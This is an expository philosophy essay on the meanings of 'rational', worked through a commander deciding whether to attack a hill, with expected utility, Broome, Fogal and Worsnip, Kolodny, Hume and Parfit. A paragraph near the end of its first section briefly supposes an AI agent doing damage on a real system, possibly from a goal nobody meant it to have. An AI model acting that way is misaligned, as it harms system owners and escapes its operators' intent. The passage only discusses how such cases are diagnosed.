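# What "Rational" Should Mean When Judging an Agent's Choices

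## What is being judged when a choice is called rational

Philosophers, economists and psychologists use the word "rational" for several related standards for judging beliefs, intentions and choices, and ordinary speakers use it more loosely. An agent is anything that acts on beliefs to get what it wants, such as a person, a government or perhaps a computer program. Someone who calls an agent's choice irrational may mean that the choice failed, that it rested on a bad belief, that the agent's attitudes did not fit together, or that the goal was a poor one. Any one of these can be true without the others.

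A commander must decide by nightfall whether to attack a hill. He values victory at +10, defeat at -15 and staying where he is at 0. These numbers are utilities: they measure how much he wants or dreads each outcome, and they need not track money or lives. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If *p* is the chance of victory, then

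EU(attack) = 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 15.

Staying put brings 0 for certain, so attacking is better only if 25*p* exceeds 15, which requires a chance of victory above 0.6. The attack's expected utility is +2.5 when that chance is 0.7 and −5 when it is 0.4.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sums up expected utility theory in the slogan "Choose the act with the highest expected utility." Classical economists often used the theory to describe how people do decide. Here it serves as a standard for how they should decide, and the commander may meet that standard without calculating anything. It is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means choosing suitable means to one's goals, given one's beliefs. The encyclopedia entry, which surveys the theory's rivals, lists four sources of trouble for it: infinite or unbounded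 values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. If the commander's scouts can only tell him that the chance of victory is between 0.5 and 0.8, the expected utility of attacking is between −2.5 and +5, and that imprecision alone could mean he can't use the theory to decide whether to attack.

Even where the theory gives an answer, it takes the commander's values and probabilities as given, and the formula includes no test of whether they are any good.

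### Five ways for the attack to go wrong

A commander has reliable scouts whose reports support a 0.7 chance of victory. He believes 0.7, attacks, and loses, as happens in three out of ten such attacks. Critics can call the result a disaster, but they cannot point to anything he should have done differently with what he had. Conversely, a commander who puts his chances at 0.4, attacks anyway and wins has still chosen badly by his own estimate.

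Now suppose there is an enemy reserve behind the hill, but scouts, deserters and a captured map all indicate that there is none. The commander believes them and again puts the probability of victory at 0.7. Anyone who knew of the reserve would put it at 0.4. He attacks on a false belief that his evidence supported. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, discuss a well-known example of this kind from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a drinker mistakes petrol for gin and tonic. In their version, the petrol looks and smells like gin and tonic, and a barman served it when the drinker ordered one. The drinker is about to make a terrible mistake, but they deny that he is irrational in any ordinary sense of the word, because he could not have known.

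In a second version of the example, the liquid looks and smells like petrol and stands in a mechanic's garage, but the drinker still believes it is gin and tonic. In the matching version of the commander's case, scouts did report the reserve, but he dismissed their report because he wanted the hill, and he still puts the probability at 0.7. He calculates correctly that attacking is the right choice given that probability, but the probability itself is the problem.

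Fogal and Worsnip use the two glasses to argue that what an agent has reason to do can depend on the facts, on the agent's evidence or on the agent's beliefs, and that the old contrast between "objective" and "subjective" reasons blurs the last two. The commander's numbers come apart in the same way:

| Expected utility of attacking | Given his beliefs | Given his evidence | Given the facts about both armies |
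|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck after a sound choice | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| False belief that the evidence supported | +2.5 | +2.5 | −5 |
| Belief that the evidence did not support | +2.5 | −5 | −5 |

All three commanders did what made sense given their own beliefs, and all three lost the battle. Only the middle column distinguishes the commander who ignored his scouts from the other two. He failed at epistemic rationality, which is forming and revising beliefs as the evidence supports.

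The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford made the same separation in *The Ethics of Belief*. He describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old emigrant ship, talks himself out of them, sends her to sea with an easy mind and collects the insurance when she sinks. Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely, and says this would lessen the owner's guilt "not one jot", because the guilt depends on whether he had a right to his belief on the evidence before him. Clifford was talking about moral guilt, which is a heavier charge than irrationality, and he thought it always wrong for anyone to believe on insufficient evidence. A reader can reject that severity and still accept that a lucky outcome does not make the owner's belief justified.

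The fuel case is different in kind. A commander intends to attack at dawn and believes that he must order fuel tonight or there will be no attack, but he does not intend to order it. Each attitude might be reasonable alone, but the combination is incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the exact form: an agent intends an end, believes that he will achieve it only if he now intends a certain means, and does not now intend that means. This wording matters because the commander's attitudes would not clash in slightly different cases. If the trucks could run on captured fuel, he might reasonably prefer that to ordering more. If the quartermaster will send fuel unasked, he need not intend to order it. If tomorrow is early enough, he can decide then.

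Coherence, which philosophers also call structural rationality, means that an agent's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together. An observer can detect incoherence from very little information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) points out that people who disagree about whether a goal is worth pursuing can still agree that an agent is incoherent if he intends the goal but not the means he believes necessary, and that they can see this without knowing what evidence he has. So an outsider who has never seen the hill can tell that the commander is at fault over the fuel, even without being able to judge whether 0.7 was a sensible estimate. Incoherence can also be fixed in more than one way. The commander can order the fuel, call off the attack, or stop believing that he needs the fuel, though dropping the belief against the evidence would be a different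 fault. Fogal and Worsnip observe that the drinker in the garage has no such choice. He can't change the smell of petrol, so he has to give up the belief.

The fuel fault is a failure of both instrumental rationality and coherence. So is the choice of the commander who attacks even though he himself estimates the probability of victory at 0.4. In both cases, the agent acts or plans against its own goals and beliefs.

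The last thing that can be judged is the goal. Suppose the hill has no military use, and the commander is willing to commit a battalion to taking it only because a rival once failed to. He scouts carefully, his evidence supports a probability of 0.7, he orders the fuel early enough, and by his own values the attack is worth +2.5. His choice can't be faulted on instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality or coherence. If he is making a mistake, it is in valuing the hill at +10.

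Fogal and Worsnip give a gentler example. Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, although she gets no great pleasure from it and has better uses for the time. They find it natural to call her irrational for that alone. She also knows she must keep a running tally but cannot be bothered to, which makes her irrational in a second way, because she is not pursuing her goal properly. They call the fault in the goal itself substantive. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons and evidence one has, so it covers the drinker's unsupported belief as well as Talia's project. They allow that the verdict might change if someone had given Talia highly misleading evidence that counting grass was worthwhile.

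Not everyone accepts that a goal can be at fault in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. His attitudes would cohere if he intended to press the button. Theories that derive an agent's reasons from his desires imply that he ought to intend this, while theories that derive reasons from what has value independently of anyone's desires presumably imply that he ought not to. Both camps can say that he lacks wisdom, in the sense of choosing good goals and revising beliefs and goals well, though philosophers give rival accounts of what wisdom requires. The two camps disagree about whether a lack of wisdom is also a lack of rationality.

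### A two-part definition, and an empty use of the word

In *Rationality* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, calls a way of thinking epistemically rational if it systematically makes beliefs match the world better, and instrumentally rational if it systematically finds better ways to achieve goals. Because "systematically" refers to results over many cases, a method that wins seven battles in ten is still a good method when it loses, and the definition rightly doesn't fault a commander for bad luck. There is a further dispute about whether rationality consists in long-run success or only usually leads to it.

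In the same essay, Yudkowsky warns that a speaker could delete "rational" from most sentences and lose nothing. "It's rational to believe the sky is blue" conveys only that the speaker thinks the sky is blue, and a title such as "Rational Dieting: Why To Choose Paleo" amounts to "I like the paleo diet". In such cases the word is only a more strident way of agreeing. An officer who says that the attack was rational may mean only that he would have attacked too. Yudkowsky considers the word useful when it describes a way of thinking in general, as in the claim that chasing sunk costs (persisting because of what one has already spent) is irrational.

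Yudkowsky's test also applies to people who reach a true conclusion by a bad method. A committee of sceptics once examined Michel Gauquelin's claim that the position of Mars at a person's birth affects the chance of becoming a famous athlete. Critics accused the committee of setting a test and then finding new reasons to reject the result when it favoured Gauquelin. Yudkowsky thinks the astrological claim is almost certainly false, but he objects to the alleged conduct because people who treat tests like that will not reliably find out what is true, even if they are sometimes right by luck, as Clifford's shipowner was.

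The two-part definition sets a standard for how well an agent pursues a goal but none for the goal itself, so the commander's wish to outdo his rival doesn't make him irrational. That may be the right result, but it follows from how Yudkowsky drew the definition, so the definition isn't evidence for it.

### Why the label matters

People use "irrational" to express disapproval, but they also use it to decide what to do about an agent, so misapplying it can lead them to the wrong response.

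*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how people ordinarily predict each other's behaviour. They treat the other person as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires he ought to have given his situation, and predict that he will act on those beliefs to further those desires. They start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as circumstances dictate. The commander's faults call for very different revisions. An enemy facing the commander who ignored his scouts should predict from what the commander believes rather than from what his evidence supports. An enemy facing the commander with the vain goal needs only to learn the goal, and then the ordinary method works. The commander with no fuel order is the hard case, because his attitudes point both to an attack and to no attack. Dennett says that cases of irrationality raise "particularly knotty problems of interpretation",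 and sets them aside.

Deterrence depends on the same diagnosis. Suppose the enemy fortifies the hill's approaches, so that defeat would have a utility of −25 for the commander instead of −15, while his chance of victory stays at 0.7. The attack's expected utility is now 7 − 7.5, or −0.5, so he stays home. The fortification deters the vain commander just as it deters the sensible one, because both weigh what they could lose. It would be a serious mistake to write the vain one off as irrational and therefore beyond deterrence. The fortification fails against a commander who has convinced himself, despite his scouts' reports, that his chance is 0.9, because he still calculates an expected utility of 6.5. A heavier threat might stop him, as might better information if he would listen to it.

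Advisers need to ask what the agent ought to do, which is a different question from what would make the agent's attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this distinction and notes that people who deliberate or give advice are characteristically asking the first question. A staff officer who knows of the hidden reserve should tell his commander about it, because saying only that an attack would cohere with the commander's beliefs would be true but useless.

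Who is to blame and what should change also depend on what went wrong. After plain bad luck, an army has no one to punish and perhaps nothing to change. If the evidence misled a careful commander, the army needs better scouts. A commander who ignores his scouts won't be helped by better ones and needs someone with the standing to contradict him. A checklist would probably fix the fuel problem, but it wouldn't fix vanity, and better scouting and supply would make a vain commander more effective at wasting battalions.

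### What evidence can settle about a word

People can agree on every fact about these commanders and still disagree about which of them to call irrational. The philosopher John Broome uses the word only for incoherence. He argues that ordinary English speakers have never used "rational" to mean responding correctly to reasons, and that philosophers invented that sense. Fogal and Worsnip reply that Broome uses that sense in his own argument, where he describes a false belief as not irrational because good but misleading evidence supports it. They add that people call flat-earthers irrational without first checking their beliefs for contradictions. Fogal and Worsnip have the stronger case about how English speakers use the word, but it does not follow that Broome is mistaken about minds or choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, philosophers on his side do not deny that an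 agent's reasons can count against what the agent does, and it is debatable how much of the dispute is merely about the label. Yudkowsky says that he is narrowing the word in a way he finds useful.

So choosing a definition is partly a matter of deciding which one is useful, and some kinds of evidence help with this more than others. Philosophers can show that two faults are distinct by describing an agent who has only one of them, and they can challenge a definition by showing that it implies verdicts its defenders will not accept. They cannot learn how common either fault is by reasoning alone. Mathematicians can prove what follows if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, and what losses become possible if they do not, but these proofs do not show whether a sensible agent must meet the conditions. Experimenters can find out which choices people call irrational, and whether people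 abandon a choice once they understand the objection to it. If people do abandon it, that is some evidence that they regard it as an error, but weaker evidence that it is one.

Historians study decisions with real stakes, but they must infer what a leader believed and wanted from the evidence that survives, and a strange goal often explains a decision as well as a bad belief would. Game theorists can work out when an agent would benefit from being irrational or seeming so, and researchers with data on conflicts can check whether such agents did benefit. Neither result makes the behaviour rational unless "rational" means beneficial to the agent. Researchers who test language models can ask the same question a thousand times with one word changed. This lets them measure inconsistency more precisely than they could with human subjects, who would not tolerate so much repetition, but they cannot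 assume that the answers express beliefs or goals at all. When an AI agent does damage on a real system, investigators may have a full log of its actions and still be unable to tell whether it had a false belief about the system, conflicting plans, or a goal that nobody meant it to have.

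## Philosophical arguments about incoherence and mistaken beliefs

A woman believes in astrology despite having plenty of evidence against it. Her beliefs don't contradict each other, and she plans her week around her horoscope, which makes sense given those beliefs. She is irrational only if irrationality covers more than incoherence.

Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Broome, hold the strict view that only incoherence is irrational. They would not call someone who believes in astrology irrational if her attitudes are coherent, but they can still say that she is careless or credulous, or that she ought not to hold that belief.

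Broome (2021), in *Rationality versus normativity*, supports his claim about English usage with the history of the word "rational", which first appears in 1398 with the meaning "having the faculty of reason". He adds that his argument doesn't depend on being right about usage, because his subject is rationality as a property of a person's mind, whatever else people use the word for.

### Lois and the fish

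Lois has a piece of fish in front of her that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason for her not to eat the fish, but she isn't irrational if she eats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this case from Broome's earlier work and links it to the principle that a person's rationality depends only on her mind. Philosophers call this the "supervenience" of rationality on the mind. If Lois would have had exactly the same thoughts, experiences and intentions with uncontaminated fish, she is equally rational in both cases.

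Broome uses this principle in his "quick objection" to the idea that rationality is responding correctly to reasons. Suppose a homeowner ought to insure her house against fire. In one version, she fills in the form and pays the premium, and the house is insured. In a second version, she does the same, but the small print restricts cover to roofs of slate, tiles or metal, and hers is cedar shingle. There is never a fire, so she never finds out. Her mind is the same in both versions, so she is equally rational in both, but she does what she ought to do only in the first. Being rational and doing what one ought therefore cannot be the same property.

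Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord defend the view Broome attacks, but they count only the reasons within the agent's reach. For Kiesewetter, these are the reasons the agent's evidence makes available; for Lord, those the agent is in a position to know. The salmonella is out of Lois's reach on either account, so she may well be rational to eat the fish. The case against astrology is within the believer's reach, so she is irrational even though she never contradicts herself. Lois's case doesn't decide between the two sides, since neither side judges her irrational.

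Lord imagines someone about to drink a glass of either petrol or gin. An authoritative card on the counter states which it is, but the drinker doesn't read it. Lord thinks the drinker is irrational if the glass holds petrol, because he could easily have known. Broome answers that if not reading the card is irrational when the glass holds petrol, it is just as irrational when the glass holds gin. This seems right, and it supports Broome's principle about minds, but it leaves open the possibility that not reading the card is irrational in both cases.

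Broome argues against Kiesewetter with the example of a man hunting a murderer. The hunter sees someone disappear behind a tree, and that fact is a reason to believe that the murderer is there. In a second version, nobody was there and the hunter only seemed to see someone. His mental state appears to be the same, but he lacks that reason because there is no such fact. Kiesewetter can reply that the appearance is as strong a reason as the fact would have been. Broome then supposes that the hunter knows nobody but the murderer could be nearby, but has also received a fairly reliable report placing the murderer in a distant city. Broome says that if someone really did go behind the tree, the hunter has conclusive reason to believe it was the murderer, but if he only seemed to see someone, the report still gives him reason to doubt it. A defender of Kiesewetter could say that the report should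 give the hunter equal doubt in both versions, since he can't tell them apart. But that answer makes only appearances matter, and Broome already complains that Kiesewetter's talk of external facts looks like a sham.

These exchanges matter for theories of reasons, but they do little to change the verdict on the astrology believer. Fogal and Worsnip point out that if an agent's evidence depends only on her mind, then what she has reason to do given that evidence plausibly depends only on her mind too. A theory of that kind can be fully consistent with the lesson of Lois's fish and still count belief in astrology as irrational. Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, do consider it irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox view among them is that a person who fails to respond to her evidence is not rational, and they now widely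 reject theories that reduce rational belief to coherence. The strict view is much more popular among philosophers who write about ethics and action.

### Whether ignoring evidence is a way of being incoherent

A strict theorist might try to account for the astrology believer by broadening the idea of coherence. Her evidence consists of things she has seen, heard and read, and her belief doesn't fit well with them. Ralph Wedgwood reasons along these lines and concludes that coherence and responding to one's evidence are the same thing.

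Fogal and Worsnip reply with an example of two people forecasting the American presidential election in August 2020. Both have a credence, or degree of confidence between 0 and 1, of 0.95 that Biden will be president. Suppose the evidence doesn't support a figure that high. The first forecaster mistakenly thinks it does, while the second correctly judges that it doesn't but keeps the same credence anyway. Only the second forecaster's confidence conflicts with their own judgment of the evidence, so anyone who calls both forecasters incoherent needs another term for this difference.

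Their other example shows that a person can hold more beliefs that the evidence contradicts than someone else does and still be more coherent. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but he has tried to fly several times and believes that he can't. His brother Tim believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he can fly too. Tim has two beliefs that his evidence contradicts and Tom has only one, so in that respect Tim is less rational. But Tim's beliefs are consistent with each other, while Tom's first two beliefs imply that he can fly, which he denies.

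Fogal and Worsnip point out that learning about Tom's failed flights gives us a new criticism of him. We already knew that he was irrational to think himself Superman. The new criticism can't be that he has ignored more evidence, because his belief that he can't fly is the one sensible belief of the three. They conclude that there are two genuine kinds of rationality, structural and substantive, and that neither a theory of coherence alone nor a theory of evidence alone can describe both brothers properly. A strict theorist could accept this description of the brothers and call Tim's fault something other than irrationality, but would still have to treat the two faults as different.

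Not every inconsistency is as bad as Tom's. An author believes each claim in her book but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake somewhere. She knows her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems wiser than an author who thinks his book flawless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers respond to this "preface paradox" by saying that the author's evidence supports an incoherent set of beliefs, while others say that her beliefs are not incoherent in the relevant sense. In either case, a strict theorist needs a more careful test for incoherence than logical inconsistency.

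### The cleaver

The rule about means and ends gives the clearest picture of what coherence demands. Write I(*x*) for "the agent intends *x*", B(*x*) for "the agent believes *x*", and R[*x*] for "rationality requires that *x*". One way to state the rule for an end *e* and a means *m* is:

R[ if I(*e*) and B(*e* only if I(*m*)), then I(*m*) ]

The commander broke this rule when he did not intend to order his fuel. The rule does not require anyone to intend the side effects of a plan. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dentist who believes that pulling a tooth will hurt must intend to use her instruments but need not intend the pain.

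In the formula, "R" stands outside the whole conditional. This makes it a wide-scope requirement. A narrow-scope requirement puts "R" inside:

If I(*e*) and B(*e* only if I(*m*)), then R[ I(*m*) ]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a 1983 example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but she does not intend to use a cleaver. Something is wrong with this combination. If the narrow-scope rule is correct, Jo's intention and belief together imply that rationality requires her to intend to use the cleaver. If people also have reason to do whatever rationality requires, Jo has given herself a reason to attack Jay with a cleaver merely by deciding to kill him as violently as possible. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", and hardly anyone accepts it.

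The wide-scope rule forbids only the combination. Similarly, a visitor can comply with a museum rule against carrying a large bag in the gallery equally well by leaving the gallery or by checking the bag in. Jo can become coherent by intending to use the cleaver or by giving up the murder. She should give up the murder because of the reasons against killing Jay, and those reasons do not come from coherence. So a wide-scope theorist can say that Jo is incoherent without saying anything in favour of using the cleaver.

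Beliefs work in the same way. A man might believe that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but have no belief about whether he can fly himself. If his two beliefs gave him a reason to believe that he can fly, a person could justify a baseless belief by adding other baseless beliefs that entail it. Broome observed that every belief would even justify itself, because every proposition entails itself. On the wide-scope view, the man can instead stop believing that he is Superman.

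Defenders of narrow scope think that the wide-scope view treats two very different changes of mind as equally rational. Someone who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly can sensibly conclude that he can fly, but it would be odd for him to stop believing that he is Superman merely because he had not yet drawn that conclusion. Many wide-scope theorists accept this point about reasoning and explain it with separate rules about which attitudes a person may base on others. These rules make their theory less tidy, but the narrow-scope theory has the harder problem. Its defenders have to say either that Jo has some reason to use the cleaver or that people may have no reason to do what rationality requires.

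### Reducing incoherence to ignored reasons

Kiesewetter and Lord want a single account of rationality, so they need to explain Tom's incoherence in terms of reasons. They propose that a set of attitudes is incoherent when no situation could give the agent adequate reasons for all of them at once. For example, nobody's evidence could adequately support both a belief and its denial, so anyone who believes both must have at least one unsupported belief. An observer can know this without knowing which belief is unsupported, which fits the earlier point that people can detect incoherence from very little information.

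An agent's attitudes can be incoherent together even when her reasons permit each one separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who may either go to the supermarket or stay at home. Her evidence indicates that she can get there only by bike. She intends to go and believes that she must cycle to get there, but she doesn't intend to cycle. These three attitudes are incoherent together, but her reasons permit her to intend the trip, her evidence supports the belief, and since she has no need to go, her reasons also permit her not to intend to cycle.

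Credences can also be incoherent even when the evidence permits each one. Suppose the evidence about a claim permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61. It must then permit a credence of either 0.4 or 0.39 in the claim's denial. Someone who gives the claim 0.61 and its denial 0.4 has chosen a permitted credence for each, but the two add up to 1.01, and the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1.

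Kolodny and Lord have suggested that forming an intention can change an agent's reasons. Once the shopper has decided to go, she has a reason to get on the bike that she lacked before. They would have to restrict this to acceptable ends, or Jo's decision to kill Jay would give her a reason to use the cleaver. Kiesewetter argues instead that a person who keeps an intention she won't carry out is liable to waste time and effort on it, so she has a reason to drop it or follow through. That is often true, but the waste may be tiny, and an intention that lasts half a minute might waste none. As for credences, a defender can deny that the evidence ever permits two different exact figures, or say that loose evidence calls for a range. Each of these replies is possible, but none is obviously true, and the shopper looks incoherent before anyone has settled which is right.

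Fogal and Worsnip have a further objection that applies even if the proposal is correct about every case. Tom has one attitude that his evidence fails to support, and Tim has two. A theory that counts only unsupported attitudes can't explain why Tom deserves a second criticism, or how Tim could be better than Tom in any respect. Its defenders could add that Tom's beliefs guarantee a failure and that this is a special fault in itself. Fogal and Worsnip reply that anyone who says this has accepted two kinds of irrationality and is using one to explain the other.

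### Kolodny's question

In 2005 Niko Kolodny asked why anyone should be rational, where "rational" means coherent. The question makes little sense for substantive rationality, because nobody needs a further reason to do what there is already most reason to do. But it is a fair question about coherence. If it makes no difference whether the shopper goes out or stays in, what is so bad about intending to go without intending to get on the bike? Broome states the disputed claim exactly: necessarily, if rationality requires a person to do something, that fact is a reason for her to do it.

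Kolodny also doubts that such a reason could play any part in sensible thinking. Someone who wonders whether it will rain looks at the clouds, and does not ask which answer would match her other beliefs. If she adopted a belief just to make her beliefs coherent, her reason would have nothing to do with whether it was true. Kolodny doesn't deny that there are requirements of coherence. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip compares coherence, on this kind of view, to the etiquette of Victorian Britain. There are right and wrong answers about what that etiquette required, but its requirements do not by themselves give anyone a reason to comply. He adds that the comparison is incomplete, because convention settled the rules of etiquette but does not seem to settle what is coherent.

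Many of Kolodny's opponents look for something valuable that coherence serves. Michael Bratman proposes governing one's own life, Christine Korsgaard proposes being an agent at all, and others have suggested being intelligible to other people. Such a proposal succeeds only if every failure of coherence damages the valuable thing and everyone always has reason to want that thing. But a man with two inconsistent beliefs about the date of a treaty can still govern his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody has yet shown that a proposal meets both conditions.

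The cleaver example also raises a problem for the wide-scope rule. Suppose Jo is psychologically unable to give up her plan to kill Jay. She can then become coherent only by intending to use the cleaver. If she has a reason to be coherent, and if a reason for an end is always a reason for whatever is necessary to achieve it, she has a reason to intend to use the cleaver, even under the wide-scope rule. Bratman replies that the reason to be coherent lapses when a person can't change the attitudes in question. Others deny that a reason for an end is always a reason for the necessary means, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this some independent support. A college can improve its policy only by unanimous vote, and an old don opposes every change. A colleague may have a reason to improve the policy, and killing the don may be the only way to do it, but many people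 would deny that the colleague has even a weak reason to kill him.

Nicholas Southwood and others say that coherence gives reasons by itself, with no further purpose behind it, much as some philosophers say that morality does. Kolodny thinks this treats mere tidiness as if it mattered for its own sake. He argues that incoherence only seems to matter. A person who believes that she has conclusive reason to see a doctor, but does not intend to go, will feel that she ought to intend it. That feeling comes from her belief about her reasons. This explanation works well for her but less well for the shopper, who may have no beliefs about her reasons. It also doesn't explain why other people criticise an incoherent agent when they think her beliefs are wrong.

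Worsnip finds a use for coherence that doesn't depend on answering Kolodny. He proposes that attitudes are incoherent when part of what it is to have them is a disposition to give up at least one of them on becoming fully aware of holding them all. Suppose you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating, and you know that you can do it only by phoning her today. You might avoid the call by never putting the two thoughts together. But if you announced that you intended to tell her, that phoning today was the only way, and that you had no intention of phoning, she would probably take it as a joke. If you were serious, Worsnip argues, you wouldn't really intend to tell her, although you might still wish that you could. On this account, incoherence is important evidence about someone's state of mind, whether or not there is always a reason to avoid it. The account is less convincing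 for people who act while fully aware that they ought not to, a difficulty listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### The commander who overrates his chances

Each of these theories implies a different verdict on the commander who puts his chance of taking the hill at 0.7 when his scouts' reports support only 0.4. For a strict theorist, the verdict depends on how he arrived at 0.7. If he read the reports in good faith but gave them too little weight, he is not irrational on Broome's view, although he is wrong to be so confident and ought not to attack. If he admits to himself that the reports don't justify 0.7 but keeps that estimate anyway, his attitudes conflict and he is irrational.

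A third possibility is that of the original commander, who dismissed the reports because he wanted the hill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that wishful thinking seems irrational because of the process that led to the belief, even if the wish and the belief do not conflict. Broome has argued for rules against basing certain attitudes on others. A strict theorist who accepts a rule against believing something because one wants it to be true could therefore call this commander irrational without judging the strength of his evidence.

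Kiesewetter and Lord would call both the commander and his intention to attack irrational in all three cases, provided that the reports were available to him. Fogal and Worsnip would agree that he is substantively irrational, but add that the commander who misread his reports in good faith is structurally rational. They can also describe a commander whose estimate is 0.7, who wants the hill as much as ever, and who stays in camp for no reason he can give. His evidence supports staying, but staying makes no sense given his own estimate and values. He resembles Tom, whose one sensible belief made him incoherent, while the commander who attacks resembles Tim.

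If Kolodny is right, the attacking commander's consistency is no reason to attack. A staff officer who wants to stop him would do better to question the scouts' reports than to look for a contradiction in his plans.

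## Philosophical arguments about bad goals and wisdom

A commander wants to take a hill only because a rival once failed to, and he has estimated his chances correctly. A staff officer who objects won't be helped by going over the scouts' reports again. The officer may think the goal is stupid, but he can call it irrational only if goals, as well as beliefs and plans, can be contrary to reason.

### Hume on the finger and the world

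In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone can neither create a desire nor oppose one. On his account, people reason in two ways: they work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and they learn from experience what causes what. Neither kind of reasoning moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and he wouldn't care about the total if he wanted neither. Reason can show him how to satisfy a desire, but it can't give him one. Hume infers that reason can't oppose a desire either, because only another impulse can hold an impulse back. When people think they feel reason struggling against passion, he says, they are often feeling a calm desire, such as the love of life, and mistaking it for reason.

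Hume's other argument, which applies directly to goals, is that only what can be false can be contrary to reason. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion, Hume's word for any desire or emotion, represents nothing. His anger no more refers to something else than his thirst or height does. He therefore finds nothing unreasonable in a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, or who accepts total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

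Hume argues that passions can go wrong only through the beliefs that come with them. He might long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but the longing stops once somebody convinces him that it doesn't. Even before then, he adds, the mistake is strictly in his judgement, not his longing. Similarly, a commander who wants a hill because he thinks guns on it could reach the enemy's bridge will lose interest when he learns that they can't. A commander who wants to outdo his rival has no such belief to correct.

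Hume's argument that desires can't be irrational because they can't be false has a consequence that most of his followers don't want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Broome's in which a hotel guest knows that the building is on fire and that he can escape only if he decides to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames consume him. He believes nothing false, so Hume would have to find nothing unreasonable in him, which is very hard to accept. If an intention can be irrational with no false belief behind it, then the fact that desires can't be false doesn't show that they can't be irrational, and anyone who wants to keep Hume's conclusion about goals needs another argument for it.

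Most of his modern followers do think the guest irrational. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the view that people can be more or less rational in choosing means, but not in having the ends they have. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, separates two claims within this view, some version of which he thinks underlies most social science and game theory. The first is that whoever has a reason for an end has a reason for the means. The second is that an agent's reasons come ultimately from whatever that agent happens to desire or care about. People can accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, someone who thinks everybody has reason to relieve suffering, whether they want to or not, will also think everybody has reason to send for a doctor. So the fact that it makes sense to take the means to one's goals is no evidence that the goals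 are beyond criticism. The claim about desires needs its own argument, and Hubin's is that reasons should be the sort of thing that typically moves people to act, as desires do.

### The madman's other wishes

Defenders of the claim about desires must say that the madman with the nuclear button ought to press it if he most wants war.

Desire-based theorists can still criticise some of what people aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants health above all but intends, out of habit, to have a smoke. A desire-based theory implies that he should not intend this. Suppose the madman values a nuclear war at +10 but values the life of his daughter, who would die in it, at +30. By his own values he would lose far more than he gained, so a desire-based theorist can tell him not to press the button. Almost everyone cares about something that a nuclear war would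 destroy, and the theorist may add that a man who values nothing but the war is too unusual to worry about.

But if the daughter dies of an illness and he has nobody else, a desire-based theory implies that he ought to press the button the next morning. It is hard to believe that she was his only reason to spare the world. Value-based theorists avoid this result because they hold that the badness of the war gives him a reason not to press the button, whatever he wants. They must then explain where such value comes from and why it should matter to a man who does not care about it. They can say that he would care if he were fully rational, but Hubin notes that defenders of every theory can make this claim about the reasons their theory recognises, and that the claim is empty.

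Nuclear war is also monstrous, so the madman is a poor test. Readers who feel sure that something is wrong with him may be reacting to his wickedness.

### Future Tuesdays

In an interview, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) describes an imaginary man who hurts nobody but himself. The man cares equally about all of his future except future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. Offered a choice between mild pain next Wednesday and agony next Tuesday, he chooses the agony. In Parfit's original version, he minds pain on a Tuesday as much as anyone would once the day arrives, and he knows beforehand that he will. Hume could not blame a false belief, because the man has none. His preferences on any given day are also consistent, so if he is irrational, it must be because of what he cares about.

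Parfit compares the man with ordinary people who postpone an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. He says they have a reason not to postpone it, because it will be worse, and no reason to postpone it just because it will then be further off, since the distance won't make it any less painful or any less theirs. The day of the week matters even less, and few people are tempted to excuse the man's indifference because so few share it.

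Sharon Street defended the man in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. A post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), summarises her argument and answers it. Street thinks the story is less clear than it looks. If the man's preferences change at midnight, he schemes on Monday to put the agony on Tuesday, then tries on Tuesday to undo the scheme. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week, and what looks like irrationality may be closer to a wrong done to someone else. Alternatively, he may stay indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Street calls this version of him Indy and imagines that he would be calm during the operation, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and would hardly suffer in the ordinary way. Someone who chooses pain that he won't suffer from is not obviously irrational.

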